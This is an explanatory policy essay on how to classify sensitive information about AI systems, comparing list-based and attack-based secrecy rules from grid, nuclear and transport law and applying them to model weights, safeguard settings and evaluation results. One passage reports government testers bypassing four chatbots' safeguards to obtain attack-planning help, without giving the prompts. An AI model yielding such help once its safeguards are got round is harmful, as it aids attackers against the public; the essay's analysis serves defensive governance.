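# Classifying security-sensitive information about AI systems by the attack it could enable

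## What it means to classify information by the attack it enables

Anyone who runs a dangerous or valuable system must decide how much information about it to keep from attackers. Many secrecy rules list the types of documents or data to keep secret. Some rules in the electricity, nuclear, transport and defence sectors instead restrict information based on what an adversary could do with it. Developers of advanced AI models now face the same decision about their own systems, with few settled rules.

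A network address in an electricity grid, such as 10.0.25.69, identifies one device on one network. Internet standards reserve every address beginning with 10 for private use, so many organisations use the same addresses internally, and nobody can reach them directly from the internet. A stranger who finds only this address learns almost nothing.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces the reliability standards for the continent's power system. For cyber security audits, NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Evidence Request Tool User Guide* (2026) sets out a table that auditors request, with one row for each covered device. The sample entry in the address column is the same address given above. Other columns give the site, the electronic perimeter around the device, its function, its manufacturer and model, its software version, and whether outside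 vendors can reach it remotely. An intruder who already has a foothold in the company's network could use the completed table to look up which device runs software with a known flaw, and then whether a vendor's remote connection leads to it. He would not need to scan the network, which creates traffic that defenders watch for.

Most people would keep a table of a control system's network addresses secret but worry less about a single address. Both are network data about the same system, so the difference must lie in what an attacker gains from each. NERC draws a similar line. Its definition of protected grid information in *CIP Definitions* (2023) leaves out single addresses "without context" and lists "collections of network addresses" as a possible example of what it covers. Yet a footnote to the audit table calls IP address information "extremely sensitive", without distinguishing one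 address from many. The two texts don't strictly conflict, since an address in that table always appears with its context. But they suggest how easily a rule about what information could be used for can become a rule about a kind of data.

### Three ways to decide

A **category control** protects everything of a listed kind without judging each item. For control networks, it might cover all network data, making the single address as secret as the table. A clerk can apply such a rule because it only requires checking whether the item's kind is on the list.

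An **attack-based test** protects information if an adversary could use it to plan or carry out an attack. This takes more work, since somebody has to imagine the attack, including who the adversary is, what the target is, and what the adversary already knows. A piece of information's *uplift* is how much it increases the adversary's chance of success, which depends heavily on these details. The audit table gives a large uplift to an intruder who has just arrived and none to one who copied it last year. The right classification for one document can therefore change when a different document leaks.

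Under rules of this type, an item's *designation* is the decision that it falls under protection. An *identification method* is the documented procedure an organisation uses to find the items it must designate. Some of these rules also contain a *harmless-item exemption*, which leaves out single pieces of information that pose no threat by themselves, such as a lone address.

Information about AI has been sorted in the same way. In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that investigators bypassed the safeguards of all four and obtained information that could help someone carry out an attack, in less than 12 hours of testing for each. GAO published that finding in November but withheld the prompts and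 methods that had worked, and the detailed findings don't name the individual platforms. A control on the whole category of "safeguard failures" would have hidden the finding as well as the prompts. Whatever rule GAO used, an attack-based test would separate them in roughly the same way, because legislators can use the finding, while the next attacker would mainly want the prompts.

Under **disclosure by default**, the holder publishes information unless whoever wants to withhold it can give a specific reason. A grid company could easily give such a reason for withholding the audit table, so all three approaches would protect it.

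Category controls, disclosure by default and attack-based tests differ in how they treat items nobody is sure about. A category control keeps a doubtful item secret if its kind is on the list, while disclosure by default releases it. Under an attack-based test, the result depends heavily on the wording. A rule that covers whatever "could" help an attacker will, read literally, cover nearly everything, and one that requires a demonstrated route to an attack will cover little.

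### The legal setting

These approaches have to work alongside four older bodies of law. The versions below are American, since that is where the best-known developers are.

*State secrets* are information that a government classifies because its release would damage national security. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016) defines classified information as information that Executive Order 13526 or the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires agencies to mark and protect against unauthorised disclosure.

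*Controlled unclassified information* is below that level. The government, or somebody acting for it, creates or possesses this information, and a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to control it. The National Archives keeps a registry of approved categories, and an official designates an item by deciding that it fits one of them, so at this step the programme is a category control. The programme does not cover a company's own data, held in its own systems, unless the data came from an agency or the company made or held it for one.

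A *trade secret* is information that has commercial value because competitors don't have it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep confidential. The owner can take legal action against people who steal or misuse it. The definition doesn't depend on how dangerous the information is, so it can cover a soft drink recipe but not a dangerous fact with no commercial value.

Of all statutes, freedom-of-information laws come closest to requiring disclosure by default. Under the federal Freedom of Information Act, anyone may request an agency's records, and the agency must release them unless an exemption applies. The exemptions cover classified information and trade secrets that companies have given to the government, among other things. The Act does not cover the files of private firms.

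A recent dispute over AI testing shows some of what this last law can and can't do. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models (the most capable models of their time), but had still not released the text by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had requested the records and sued. The government then handed over 132 pages, as the AI commentator Gary Marcus reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026), though he called the result "very partly" revealing. Despite an agreement with the nonprofit that September, the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The Act therefore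 allowed an outsider to sue and obtain some records, but not the most important ones.

As a rule, none of the four bodies of law requires a developer to consider what an attacker could do with a given document in its own files. The two government secrecy regimes mainly cover information that the government owns or that someone produced for it. Freedom-of-information law doesn't apply to the developer at all. Trade-secret law does, but it protects information that is worth money.

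### The AI information at issue

Three kinds of information raise the problem most sharply, and they differ a good deal in who has a legitimate reason to see them.

**Model weights** are the learned numbers that hold an AI model's capabilities. For a frontier model, they fill terabytes of storage. The research organisation RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a finished model costs an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). This gap makes the weights worth stealing, because a thief gets the product of the developer's data, computing power and research in one file. He then needs only enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which he may be able to infer from the weights. He can also alter the model, and nobody monitors what he does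 with it.

Developers normally keep a model's weights on servers they control. Some publish the weights, and after that, as RAND points out, securing particular copies has no value. When weights stay secret, the outsiders who most want them are thieves, including state-backed ones. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below the third of RAND's five security levels. That may be enough against criminals but not against a capable government. These reports are second-hand, but Anthropic had itself acknowledged in August that its defences were insufficient against government-backed hackers using advanced techniques.

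Outside evaluators are also interested in a model's internal states, though they rarely need a copy of the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes interfaces that let evaluators study these states while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Such access still carries some risk, because an evaluator could use it to work out parts of the model's design.

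**Safeguard configurations** are the settings and design details of the measures that stop misuse of a model. A typical measure is a classifier, a second, smaller model that scores requests or answers for danger and is triggered when the score reaches a set threshold. The developer holds this information. Evaluators and regulators want to see it so they can judge whether the safeguards work, and people trying to bypass the safeguards want it too.

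Charnock and colleagues sort the information a developer might share with an evaluator about its safeguards into three levels. At the lowest level, the evaluator gets a list of the measures in place and the types of incident the company tracks. The middle level adds error rates, filter thresholds and the architecture of the filters. At the fullest level, the evaluator can work with the classifiers directly and see the data used to train refusals, including collections of adversarial prompts. The boundaries are not sharp, as filter thresholds appear at the middle level in the paper's table but at the fullest level in its text. This may partly reflect how hard it is to judge the sensitivity of a single setting.

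**Dangerous-capability evaluations** test whether a model can help with serious harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Information about them includes the questions and tasks, the techniques for drawing out the model's full ability, the transcripts, the results, and the thresholds at which a result counts as alarming. Developers hold most of it, and outside evaluators and government testing bodies hold some. Developers sometimes disclose very little. Charnock and colleagues mention a case in which OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, only an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Full disclosure can be dangerous, however, because a complete transcript may contain details about specific pathogens or weaknesses in the safeguards.

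Many more people want evaluation results than want the other two kinds of information. Nobody needs the weights to hold a developer to account, but it is hard to see how governments, customers or the public could do so without knowing something about what the tests found. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on reviewers who work inside AI companies, notes that announcing only that a review took place gives outsiders no basis for judging whether the developer dealt with the problems. Governments can also withhold information. The US government's testing centre has stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), and Congress began asking why in August.

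### Where the approaches part

The three approaches disagree largely about whether anyone can judge items individually. An exemption for harmless items assumes that someone can. The opposing concern is *aggregation risk*, also called the mosaic effect, in which individually harmless items may enable an attack when someone combines them. The choice of unit also matters. A single number from a model's weights is useless, but the whole file is the model, so it makes no sense to judge weights number by number. By contrast, an editor can remove a paragraph from an evaluation report and leave the rest readable. Such *redaction*, or removing passages before publishing or sharing a document, only makes sense if the remaining passages are safe together.

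People also dispute whether secrecy denies an attacker anything. For unpublished weights it plainly does, since anyone who can't steal them must pay for the data, computing power and research needed to reproduce them. This is much less clear for safeguard configurations, because anyone with an account can probe a public model and learn by trial what it blocks. GAO's investigators needed less than 12 hours per platform. That is weak evidence about how long other attackers would need, because GAO agreed that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and said that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. It also doesn't show how much faster the investigators would have been with the configuration, which is the measurement needed for an attack-based test.

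A developer that decides what to withhold about its own model may have reasons that have nothing to do with attackers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's commitment to publish its evaluations while taking care both to minimise "information hazards" and to protect commercially sensitive information. Either may be a fair reason for a redaction, but a reader can't tell which one the company relied on, or whether it was hiding an embarrassing result. The reviewers ask for more detail on redaction criteria set in advance, to limit the company's discretion. Such criteria would help, but probably not much unless someone outside the company can compare the redacted text with the full version.

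## The case for an attack-based test: rules from the grid, nuclear sites, transport and defence

Most security rules withhold information because it might help somebody carry out an attack. An attack-based test applies that reason directly to each item. With a list of protected kinds of information, officials have to guess in advance what would help an attacker. The list will deny engineers, researchers or neighbours some information that they need and that wouldn't help an attacker, and it will omit some that would help an attacker a great deal, sometimes because the technology involved didn't exist when officials wrote the list.

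Electricity regulation provides a recent test of that last point. Some grid companies want to run their control software on virtual machines, which are software versions of a computer. Several virtual machines can share one physical host, and an intruder would want to know which ones do, because control of the host may give him control of them all. The current definition of protected grid information covers a file describing a control system's shared hosts because somebody could use the file to break in, even though the definition doesn't mention shared hosts.

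In March 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity and gas, approved changes to NERC's standards to accommodate virtual machines. FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) lists the definition of protected information among the terms that change. In its final draft of the new definition, NERC shortened some names and added shared hardware to the examples, but did not change the attack-based part.

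The attack-based test did not need a new list of information, but NERC had to update the list of systems by changing its definition of a critical device to include virtual ones. The test still depends on someone first deciding which systems are worth defending.

### The grid's definition, clause by clause

NERC's definition began as a category control. NERC's *Definitions of Terms Used in Version 5 CIP Cyber Security Standards* (2012) is a marked-up draft that shows both the November 2011 and April 2012 wording. One version is a list, almost certainly the older one, since the other nearly matches the definition in today's glossary. The list covered security procedures, network diagrams, security configurations, and plans for disaster recovery and incident response. It also covered floor plans and equipment layouts if they marked how important each system was. It gave network addresses as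 an example of a security configuration, so the address 10.0.25.69 would probably have counted on its own.

Five months later the drafters had replaced the list with a test of what an attacker could do. In 2013 FERC approved the standards that used the new definition, and its order took effect in February 2014.

The definition of BES Cyber System Information (BCSI) first requires the information to be about a *BES Cyber System*, a group of devices that performs a task on which the reliability of the Bulk Electric System (BES) depends. A device counts if its loss or misuse would harm the grid's operation within 15 minutes. The definition therefore excludes a plan of the head office's email network, though an intruder might well start an attack there.

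Under the attack-based test, BCSI is information that "could be used to gain unauthorized access or pose a security threat" to such a system. The word "could" sets no minimum probability, and the phrase doesn't specify who the attacker is or how much the information has to help him. Unauthorised access is the more definite criterion, and a password or a firewall configuration plainly meets it. "Pose a security threat" also covers information that doesn't give access, such as a recovery plan, which would show an attacker which backups to destroy first.

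The harmless-item exemption limits this broad test by excluding "individual pieces of information that by themselves do not pose a threat" or that nobody could use to gain access. Besides the lone network address, NERC's examples are device names, the names of electronic perimeters, and policy statements. A device name helps an attacker recognise a device he has already reached. He can learn what the company requires from a policy statement, such as a rule that staff must change their passwords every 90 days, but not whether staff comply.

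The exemption makes most sense if an item must both pose no security threat and give no access. Read literally, though, its "or" exempts an item that meets either condition. A recovery plan would then be exempt because it gives no access, and the words "pose a security threat" would have almost no effect. A whole recovery plan is hardly an "individual piece" of information, but a company that wanted to designate as little as possible could still argue for the literal reading. The words "by themselves" also leave open how to treat several exempt items once someone combines them.

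After the exemption, the definition gives examples of what BCSI "may include": non-public security information that could help someone get in, collections of network addresses, and network topology, which is the map of what connects to what. An unlisted item can still be BCSI. The April 2012 draft had nearly the same examples. The main change since then is that the security information must be non-public.

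NERC's *Technical Rationale and Justification for Reliability Standard CIP-011-X* (2021), written for a later version of the standard, explains why public information is different. Its example is vendor manuals on public websites, which the standard was not intended to cover. Such a manual may contain a device's default password, which would help an attacker. But the attacker can download the manual from the vendor, so a company would gain no protection by locking up its own copy. A rule that listed "passwords" as sensitive would wrongly cover these manuals.

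#### Which version is in force

The Critical Infrastructure Protection standard CIP-011 requires companies to protect BCSI. The current version is CIP-011-3. In *CIP-011-3 R1*, a presentation for the body that oversees NERC's standards in Texas, Mejia (2026) named the standard's information-protection requirement as a focus for compliance monitoring this year. In a March 2026 order, FERC approved the next version, CIP-011-4.1, along with the revised definition. Published accounts differ on when it will replace CIP-011-3.

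Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives 1 April 2028 as the new standards' effective date. ReliabilityFirst's *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026), from another of the regional bodies, gives 1 July 2028. The July date must be right, because the standards start on the first day of the first calendar quarter after the order has been in effect for 24 months. Troutman Energy Report itself gives the order's effective date as 26 May 2026, so the 24 months end on 26 May 2028 and the next quarter begins on 1 July.

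Companies may adopt the new versions early, but no sooner than late November 2026, six months after the order took effect. Until then, CIP-011-3 and the older definition apply to every US company the standard covers.

#### How a company finds its BCSI

CIP-011-3 requires each company to have at least one method for identifying BCSI and at least one for protecting it. The company chooses how to identify it. According to NERC's rationale, a company may mark documents individually or declare everything in a certain repository to be BCSI.

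The second option is a category control based on location. It takes little effort, but it also protects device names and policy statements stored in the repository, which the definition exempts. This probably does little harm at a grid company, since the files were never public and most people who need them work there. An AI developer could do the same with its classifier settings, but less easily with evaluation results, which many outsiders need to see.

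### The energy regulator's four conditions

FERC's own rule covers a different set of papers. Companies file engineering documents with it when they apply for a licence or report on their networks, and the public could ask to see these under freedom-of-information law. The rule is FERC's *Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII)*, and as it stood in April 2020 it covered "specific engineering, vulnerability, or detailed design information" about critical infrastructure that met four conditions:

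1. It gives details about the production, transport or distribution of energy.
2. It "could be useful to a person in planning an attack on critical infrastructure".
3. It is exempt from mandatory disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act.
4. It does more than give the infrastructure's general location.

Only the condition about planning an attack is attack-based, and FERC has relied on it heavily. FERC first proposed to count as critical only systems so vital that their loss would be debilitating, wording it took from the USA PATRIOT Act. FERC's *Critical Energy Infrastructure Information* (2003), the final rule that created the regime, instead counted any system whose loss would "negatively affect" security, the economy, or public health or safety. FERC reasoned that a small facility can matter a great deal as part of a larger network, and that a vague threshold would invite disputes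 over which facilities were above it. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press objected that all major energy infrastructure would now be covered. FERC answered that the other conditions, including usefulness to terrorists, limited the scope.

The condition "could be useful" excludes too little for that answer to work, because almost any engineering drawing of a power station could be of some use to someone planning to damage it.

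The condition about freedom of information limited what FERC could withhold in 2003. FERC said it would withhold information only if an existing exemption in the Freedom of Information Act applied, and some commenters doubted that any did. Section 215A of the Federal Power Act has since specifically exempted designated information, so the condition probably matters much less now, at least for electricity.

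Most commenters in 2003 wanted FERC to protect the locations of energy infrastructure too. FERC checked the internet and found interactive maps of nuclear sites and detailed government survey maps for sale. It excluded locations because it concluded that a terrorist could find most energy infrastructure from public sources, and that it should not withhold what others published.

The line was hard to draw in detail. For gas, FERC protected diagrams of valves and piping and any drawing that labelled the control centre, but not the sheets showing a pipeline's route. For dams, it protected satellite coordinates given to two or more decimal places, but not the survey maps showing where the dams stood. If the two decimal places meant hundredths of a degree, such coordinates were accurate only to about a kilometre, much less precise than the maps. FERC also asked companies to mark some location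 documents as public but not for the internet. People could still read these in its public reference room, but collecting them in bulk was slower.

FERC was stricter about electricity. It treated the maps and diagrams that utilities use to plan transmission as CEII because they showed how facilities relate to one another, not just where they are. An attacker might well find those relationships useful. But FERC also saw far less public need for the maps, since it doesn't license transmission lines or conduct the environmental reviews for them. In effect, it was weighing danger against usefulness to everyone else, although the definition of CEII mentions only the danger.

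The balancing is explicit when someone requests a document. A person with a particular need can apply to the CEII Coordinator, sign a non-disclosure agreement and receive it. Freedom-of-information law does not allow this selective release, because an agency must give all requesters whatever it gives one. A landowner near a project can get detailed route sheets containing CEII by proving ownership of the land, without signing anything.

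A designation also lasts at most five years unless FERC renews it, and FERC can remove it sooner if the information could no longer be used to impair the energy system. Both rules suit an attack-based test, because information becomes less useful to an attacker as equipment changes. But even after a designation lapses, FERC keeps the document non-public until the Coordinator decides to release it.

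### Higher thresholds in nuclear and transport law

American nuclear law requires much more than possible usefulness before it restricts information. The Atomic Energy Act has two provisions for sensitive unclassified information. The Department of Energy's category, *Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information*, covers matters such as the design and security of facilities in the weapons programme. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian reactors, uses the category *Safeguards Information* for the physical protection of plants and nuclear material.

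The two agencies apply nearly the same threshold. An official must reasonably expect disclosure to have a significant adverse effect on public health and safety or on national security by "significantly increasing the likelihood" of theft, diversion or sabotage. For the Department of Energy, the illegal production of nuclear weapons also counts. Congress told both agencies to apply only the minimum restrictions needed.

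This is close to a legal definition of uplift. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a saboteur's chance of success is 1 in 1,000 without a document and 1.1 in 1,000 with it. The document "could be useful" to him, so it would meet FERC's condition, but few people would call the increase significant. A harder case is a document that raises the chance from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000, a tenfold increase that still leaves a very small probability. The phrase doesn't specify whether to measure the ratio or the difference, though the separate requirement of a significant adverse effect suggests that the size of the possible harm should matter too. A tenfold increase in a tiny risk of a reactor accident may be worth preventing.

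A high threshold requires evidence that is rarely available. Reactor staff apply a list instead of calculating whether a document meets the threshold. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulations list the kinds of document that count as Safeguards Information, such as security plans, alarm system layouts and the procedures guards follow in an attack. The statutory test mainly limits what the regulators may put on the list. This division seems sensible because regulators can spend months on a question that staff would have to answer in a minute.

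Transport law combines a general test with a list more openly. *Sensitive Security Information* is information from security work that the Transportation Security Administration finds would be "detrimental to the security of transportation" if disclosed. Privacy and trade secrets are separate grounds for protection. "Would" requires more certainty than "could", but "detrimental" sets no minimum level of harm, so minor harm is enough. The regulations then list sixteen categories, including security programmes and screening procedures. The last covers any other information the agency decides is sensitive, so the agency can protect a new kind of information without first amending the list.

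For an AI developer, the choice between these thresholds may matter more than the choice to use an attack-based test. A developer could justify withholding nearly any detail of its safeguards under "could be useful". The nuclear wording would require it to estimate how much a detail helps an attacker, which very few people have measured.

### Operations security starts with the adversary

People applying any of these rules start with a document and consider what an attacker could do with it. Military planners also use a method called *operations security*, which starts with the attacker and works back to the information. The United States developed it during the Vietnam War, after finding that its forces were giving away their plans through routine, unclassified activity. A 1988 presidential directive extended it across the government's national security work as a five-step process.

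Planners first identify the *critical information*, the facts an adversary would need to defeat the operation. They then work out which adversaries exist and what those adversaries can collect, and look for ways the critical information might leak. Next they estimate the risk, and finally they choose countermeasures. Because planners start with what the adversary needs, they can identify critical information that isn't in a document, such as a convoy's regular departure time, and may respond by varying that time.

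This is the most thorough form of attack-based thinking because it considers a particular adversary with particular gaps in his knowledge, which the grid definition does not. It also takes the most work, and its results go out of date when the adversary learns something new. It makes a poor legal rule because two competent teams could start from different adversaries and protect different things, and an inspector would struggle to say that either had broken the rule. For a company writing its own list of protected items, however, it seems better than starting from how its documents are filed.

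### One substation diagram under each rule

A transmission company has a diagram of the control network at one of its substations. It shows the relays that trip the circuit breakers, the gateway that connects them to the control centre, the address and model of each device, and the link through which a vendor can log in remotely. The company also has a map that marks the substation with a dot, and a simplified diagram for training courses that shows unlabelled boxes joined by lines.

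The table applies four of the tests to these documents. The results are interpretations of the wording, and an official could decide some of them differently. The last column is hypothetical because nuclear law wouldn't normally apply to a substation.

| Document | NERC's list of 2011 | BCSI definition in force | CEII, if the company files it with FERC | Nuclear threshold, if it applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
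| Full network diagram | Protected as a network diagram | Protected, as it could help an intruder get in | Protected | Probably protected, if an official can explain how it makes sabotage much likelier |
| Simplified training version | Protected, as it is still a network diagram | Doubtful | Probably not, as it lacks specific or detailed design | Not protected |
| Map with a dot | Not protected | Not protected, as it reveals nothing about the control system | Not protected, as it gives only the general location | Not protected |

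The tests give the same result for the full diagram and the map but differ on the training version. The 2011 list protects it, even though the drawing would look much the same for hundreds of other substations and an attacker who already knows how substations work would learn nothing from it. The BCSI definition is less clear, because its examples include "network topology" and the drawing does show a kind of topology. A company could defend either protecting the drawing out of caution or leaving it unprotected to train contractors cheaply.

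Two other differences don't appear in the table. CIP-011 exempts companies that own no control systems of high or medium importance to the grid. If a small company owned the substation, the diagram would be just as useful to an intruder but would not fall under the standard. The diagram becomes CEII only if FERC or another federal agency has it, so a copy in the company's own files may be BCSI but is not CEII, even though it would be just as useful to a thief.

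Operations security would lead to a different kind of answer. If the most likely attacker is a former employee of the vendor, he may already have the diagram. If he does, keeping it secret would not stop him, and the company would do better to change how the remote link works.

### The charge of over-designation

Critics of attack-based tests argue that officials who have to imagine an attack will think of one that any information could enable. The conduct of the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) after 11 September 2001 looks like a good example. A month after the attacks, it began withdrawing public documents. According to FERC's 2003 account, staff first cut off access to everything on oversized pages, because such pages usually held maps and detailed diagrams. They then went through other categories of documents about dams, gas pipelines and transmission lines. The removals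 affected tens of thousands of documents, and FERC later found that some of them contained no critical energy infrastructure information (CEII).

FERC's removal of documents is weaker evidence against attack-based tests than it looks. FERC said its staff did not review the documents one by one. They removed whole categories that seemed likely to contain something dangerous, because that was quick. Although the motive was fear of an attack, staff chose what to remove by category and made the mistakes one would expect from that method, such as treating large pages as dangerous.

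The attack-based definition that followed also had a problem, because FERC's 2002 proposal covered any "information about" critical infrastructure that related to energy and could be useful in planning an attack. In 2006, FERC's Order No. 683 narrowed the definition to specific engineering, vulnerability or detailed design information that gives details about energy production or supply, rather than merely "relates to" them. Another change broadened the definition. The proposal had excluded information that simply gave a facility's location, but the later text excludes only its *general* location, which leaves more room to protect precise coordinates.

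FERC left the attack-based phrase as broad as before and put a description of the protected kinds of information in front of it. This concession to category control was probably wise, because a clerk can recognise "detailed design information" but would struggle to decide what to protect using only the phrase "could be useful to a person in planning an attack".

The procedure also discourages over-designation somewhat. A company that wants CEII treatment must justify it, say how long it should last, separate the sensitive passages where feasible, and supply a redacted version for the public. But FERC keeps the material non-public from the moment the company makes the claim, without ruling on whether the claim is right. If nobody asks for the document, FERC may never have to rule, so a company that labels too much risks little beyond extra paperwork.

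Outsiders could at least object to FERC's decisions to withhold documents. Between October 2001 and mid-January 2003, FERC received 212 freedom-of-information requests for documents it had withdrawn. Only two requesters filed timely appeals against a refusal to release CEII, and both wanted the same annual transmission report. FERC's refusals may have been mostly sound, or people may have given up. Either way, the requests exposed some of FERC's decisions to people with a reason to dispute them. If a private AI developer withheld too much from an evaluation report, outsiders could not file an equivalent request.

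## The case for controlling whole categories: from nuclear secrets to model weights

FERC's staff withdrew too many documents after September 2001, but the agency could put them back. Releasing a dangerous file can't be undone, because an attacker who has it can keep copying it even if the file is later ruled dangerous. By 2024, RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable AI models of its time had leaked permanently. The models came from Meta and the French developer Mistral.

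Supporters of category control argue that this makes it not worthwhile to judge items one by one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing a document is worth 1 unit to the public and that an attack using it would do a million units of harm. An official should then withhold the document if the chance of it leading to such an attack is above one in a million. Nobody can read a technical paper and tell whether that chance is one in a million or one in ten million. If the official can't tell dangerous papers from harmless ones that precisely, reading them all adds delay without improving accuracy, and he might as well withhold the whole category.

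That conclusion depends on the possible loss being catastrophic. If the worst attack would cause a loss of only 100 units, the official should withhold the document only when the chance of that attack is above one in a hundred, and an expert might be able to judge whether it is. The argument is therefore much stronger for the design of a hydrogen bomb than for the floor plan of a substation.

Category control also protects new discoveries sooner. Under an attack-based test, a discovery has no protection until somebody has considered what an attacker could do with it, and its discoverer may email colleagues about it in the meantime. If the discovery falls within a category that is already controlled, the duty to keep it secret applies from the first day.

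### Nuclear secrets that nobody has to designate

The nuclear thresholds described earlier, which require a significant increase in the likelihood of theft or sabotage, apply to unclassified information. The Atomic Energy Act has no such threshold for weapons design. It defines *Restricted Data* as "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material, such as plutonium; and the use of that material to produce energy (quoted in Mark and Scher, 2025, *Governing AI R&D*). The only exception is data that officials have declassified or removed from the category.

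Most information becomes classified only when an official decides to classify it. Restricted Data is classified from the moment it exists, which is why lawyers call it "born secret". *AI “Born Secret”?*, by Zhang and Henderson, explains that this applies whether the information originates in a government laboratory, a private company or the notebook of a Princeton undergraduate. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a physics student at Princeton, designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public sources, and the government classified his work.

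Physicists had begun to keep such secrets before any law required it. Early in the Second World War, several of them withheld papers from publication, in an effort reportedly led by the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard. Arvin Quist, whose history of classification Mark and Scher cite, thought the most important of these papers was probably one measuring how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. It indicated that graphite, a form of carbon, would work very well in a reactor. German scientists got similar measurements wrong and turned to heavy water, but never obtained enough of it.

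A clerk applying an attack-based test would probably have released the number, because a number describing carbon doesn't look like a weapons secret. But the example favours category control less clearly than it seems to, because no list existed in 1940 and the physicists picked out that paper by working out what Germany could do with it. They could do this because they were among the few people in the world who understood the problem, and no agency can count on having such people for every document.

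Restricted Data stays restricted unless officials decide to release it. Since 1954 the test has been whether release would create "undue risk", and the Department of Energy keeps a running list of what it has declassified. Officials still judge individual items, but Congress moved that judgement to the end of the process, so a delay leaves information secret instead of exposed.

#### The Progressive case

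In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how to build a hydrogen bomb. Morland had interviewed scientists and Department of Energy employees and relied on public information. The government accepted that the underlying science was public but argued that the danger lay in presenting "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". A federal district court granted a preliminary injunction, with some apprehension.

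The most aggressive feature of the born-secret rule is that a person can create Restricted Data by combining public facts and then have no right to communicate the result. The injunction against the magazine held, but the government dropped its case after a newspaper, the *Press Connection*, published a letter on the development of the bomb. No higher court ever ruled on whether the injunction was lawful, so the decision binds nobody else.

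The arguments in court matter more for AI than the outcome. The Act didn't require the government to show that the article would help anyone build a bomb, but the First Amendment effectively did, because courts presume that a *prior restraint*, an order forbidding publication in advance, is unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the standard was that publication must surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. The judge in the *Progressive* case thought that publishing instructions for a hydrogen bomb could meet it. Once somebody challenged the category control in court, the government had to defend it with something close to an attack-based test, with a far higher threshold than FERC's "could be useful".

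### Extending the rule to AI

Mark and Scher consider what would happen if Congress wrote a similar law for AI research. One argument for it is that knowledge may be the main barrier in AI. A group that wants a nuclear weapon needs a design and either plutonium or enriched uranium, which are both hard to get, whereas the computing power needed to use a new AI training method is on sale. Another argument is that private companies make many of the discoveries, and a born-secret rule would cover a company's own research, which most secrecy law doesn't.

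In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) proposes a narrower approach, with three tiers of control based on a model's capabilities, such as strategic planning, and its potential for military use. Arnold, a political scientist who has written at length about the harm excessive government secrecy does, is not an obvious advocate of more of it. He would leave low-risk models almost unregulated. For intermediate models, he would require transparency but have the state enforce secrecy for especially sensitive assets, such as weights and new algorithms. He would treat high-risk models and the methods for building them as state secrets and require security clearances for staff.

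Arnold's scheme is partly attack-based, because somebody first judges how dangerous the model is. The category control applies only after that, and it covers everything of the listed kinds. Most of the difficulty is in that first judgment, since a mistake about the model's tier would affect every file about it.

The legal objections to a full born-secret rule are serious. According to Mark and Scher, no agency has the authority to classify private AI research, and courts now expect explicit authorization from Congress before an agency decides a question this large. A law that stopped researchers from publishing would also be a prior restraint. The government had direct evidence of what nuclear weapons could do. Mark and Scher point out that AI had no comparable demonstration when they wrote, and they doubt that a speculative danger would be enough, however grave.

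They also expect courts to treat different kinds of AI information differently. In *Bernstein v. Department of State*, a case about an encryption program called Snuffle, the courts treated source code that researchers discuss with one another as speech. The Ninth Circuit declined to extend this to object code, which only instructs a machine. Training algorithms resemble source code, since engineers write, read and debate them. Weights are closer to object code, because nobody discusses a model parameter by parameter. If that comparison holds, a government could restrict weights much more easily than research, though the Supreme Court has never ruled on this.

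A practical objection to controlling whole categories is that they can cover too much. A category such as "all data concerning the design of advanced AI" would include university courses, chip manuals and much of the research on making models safe. Nuclear law had a milder version of this problem, and Congress loosened the law in 1954 so that industry could build power stations. AI has far more civilian uses than fission, and openness has benefits of its own.

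Part of the existing Act may already apply to AI. Zhang and Henderson argue that if someone could extract nuclear weapons information from a model's published weights, the weights themselves might be born secret. For a closed model, whose developer can filter its outputs, perhaps only the outputs would be. A developer could therefore hold Restricted Data without knowing it, and might have to extract the information from the model to find out. Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish clear thresholds and tell developers how to test for the problem. But they doubt that information controls are the right tool if an ordinary person with a chatbot can reconstruct the protected information. In that case, they suggest, governments might do better to concentrate on later steps in making a weapon, presumably including obtaining plutonium for a bomb.

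### Weights, where the two approaches mostly agree

The unpublished weights of a frontier model meet any attack-based test for control, including the nuclear one, because that one file contains the model's whole capability. Controlling such weights as a category gives the same result with less work, because no one has to write a threat assessment.

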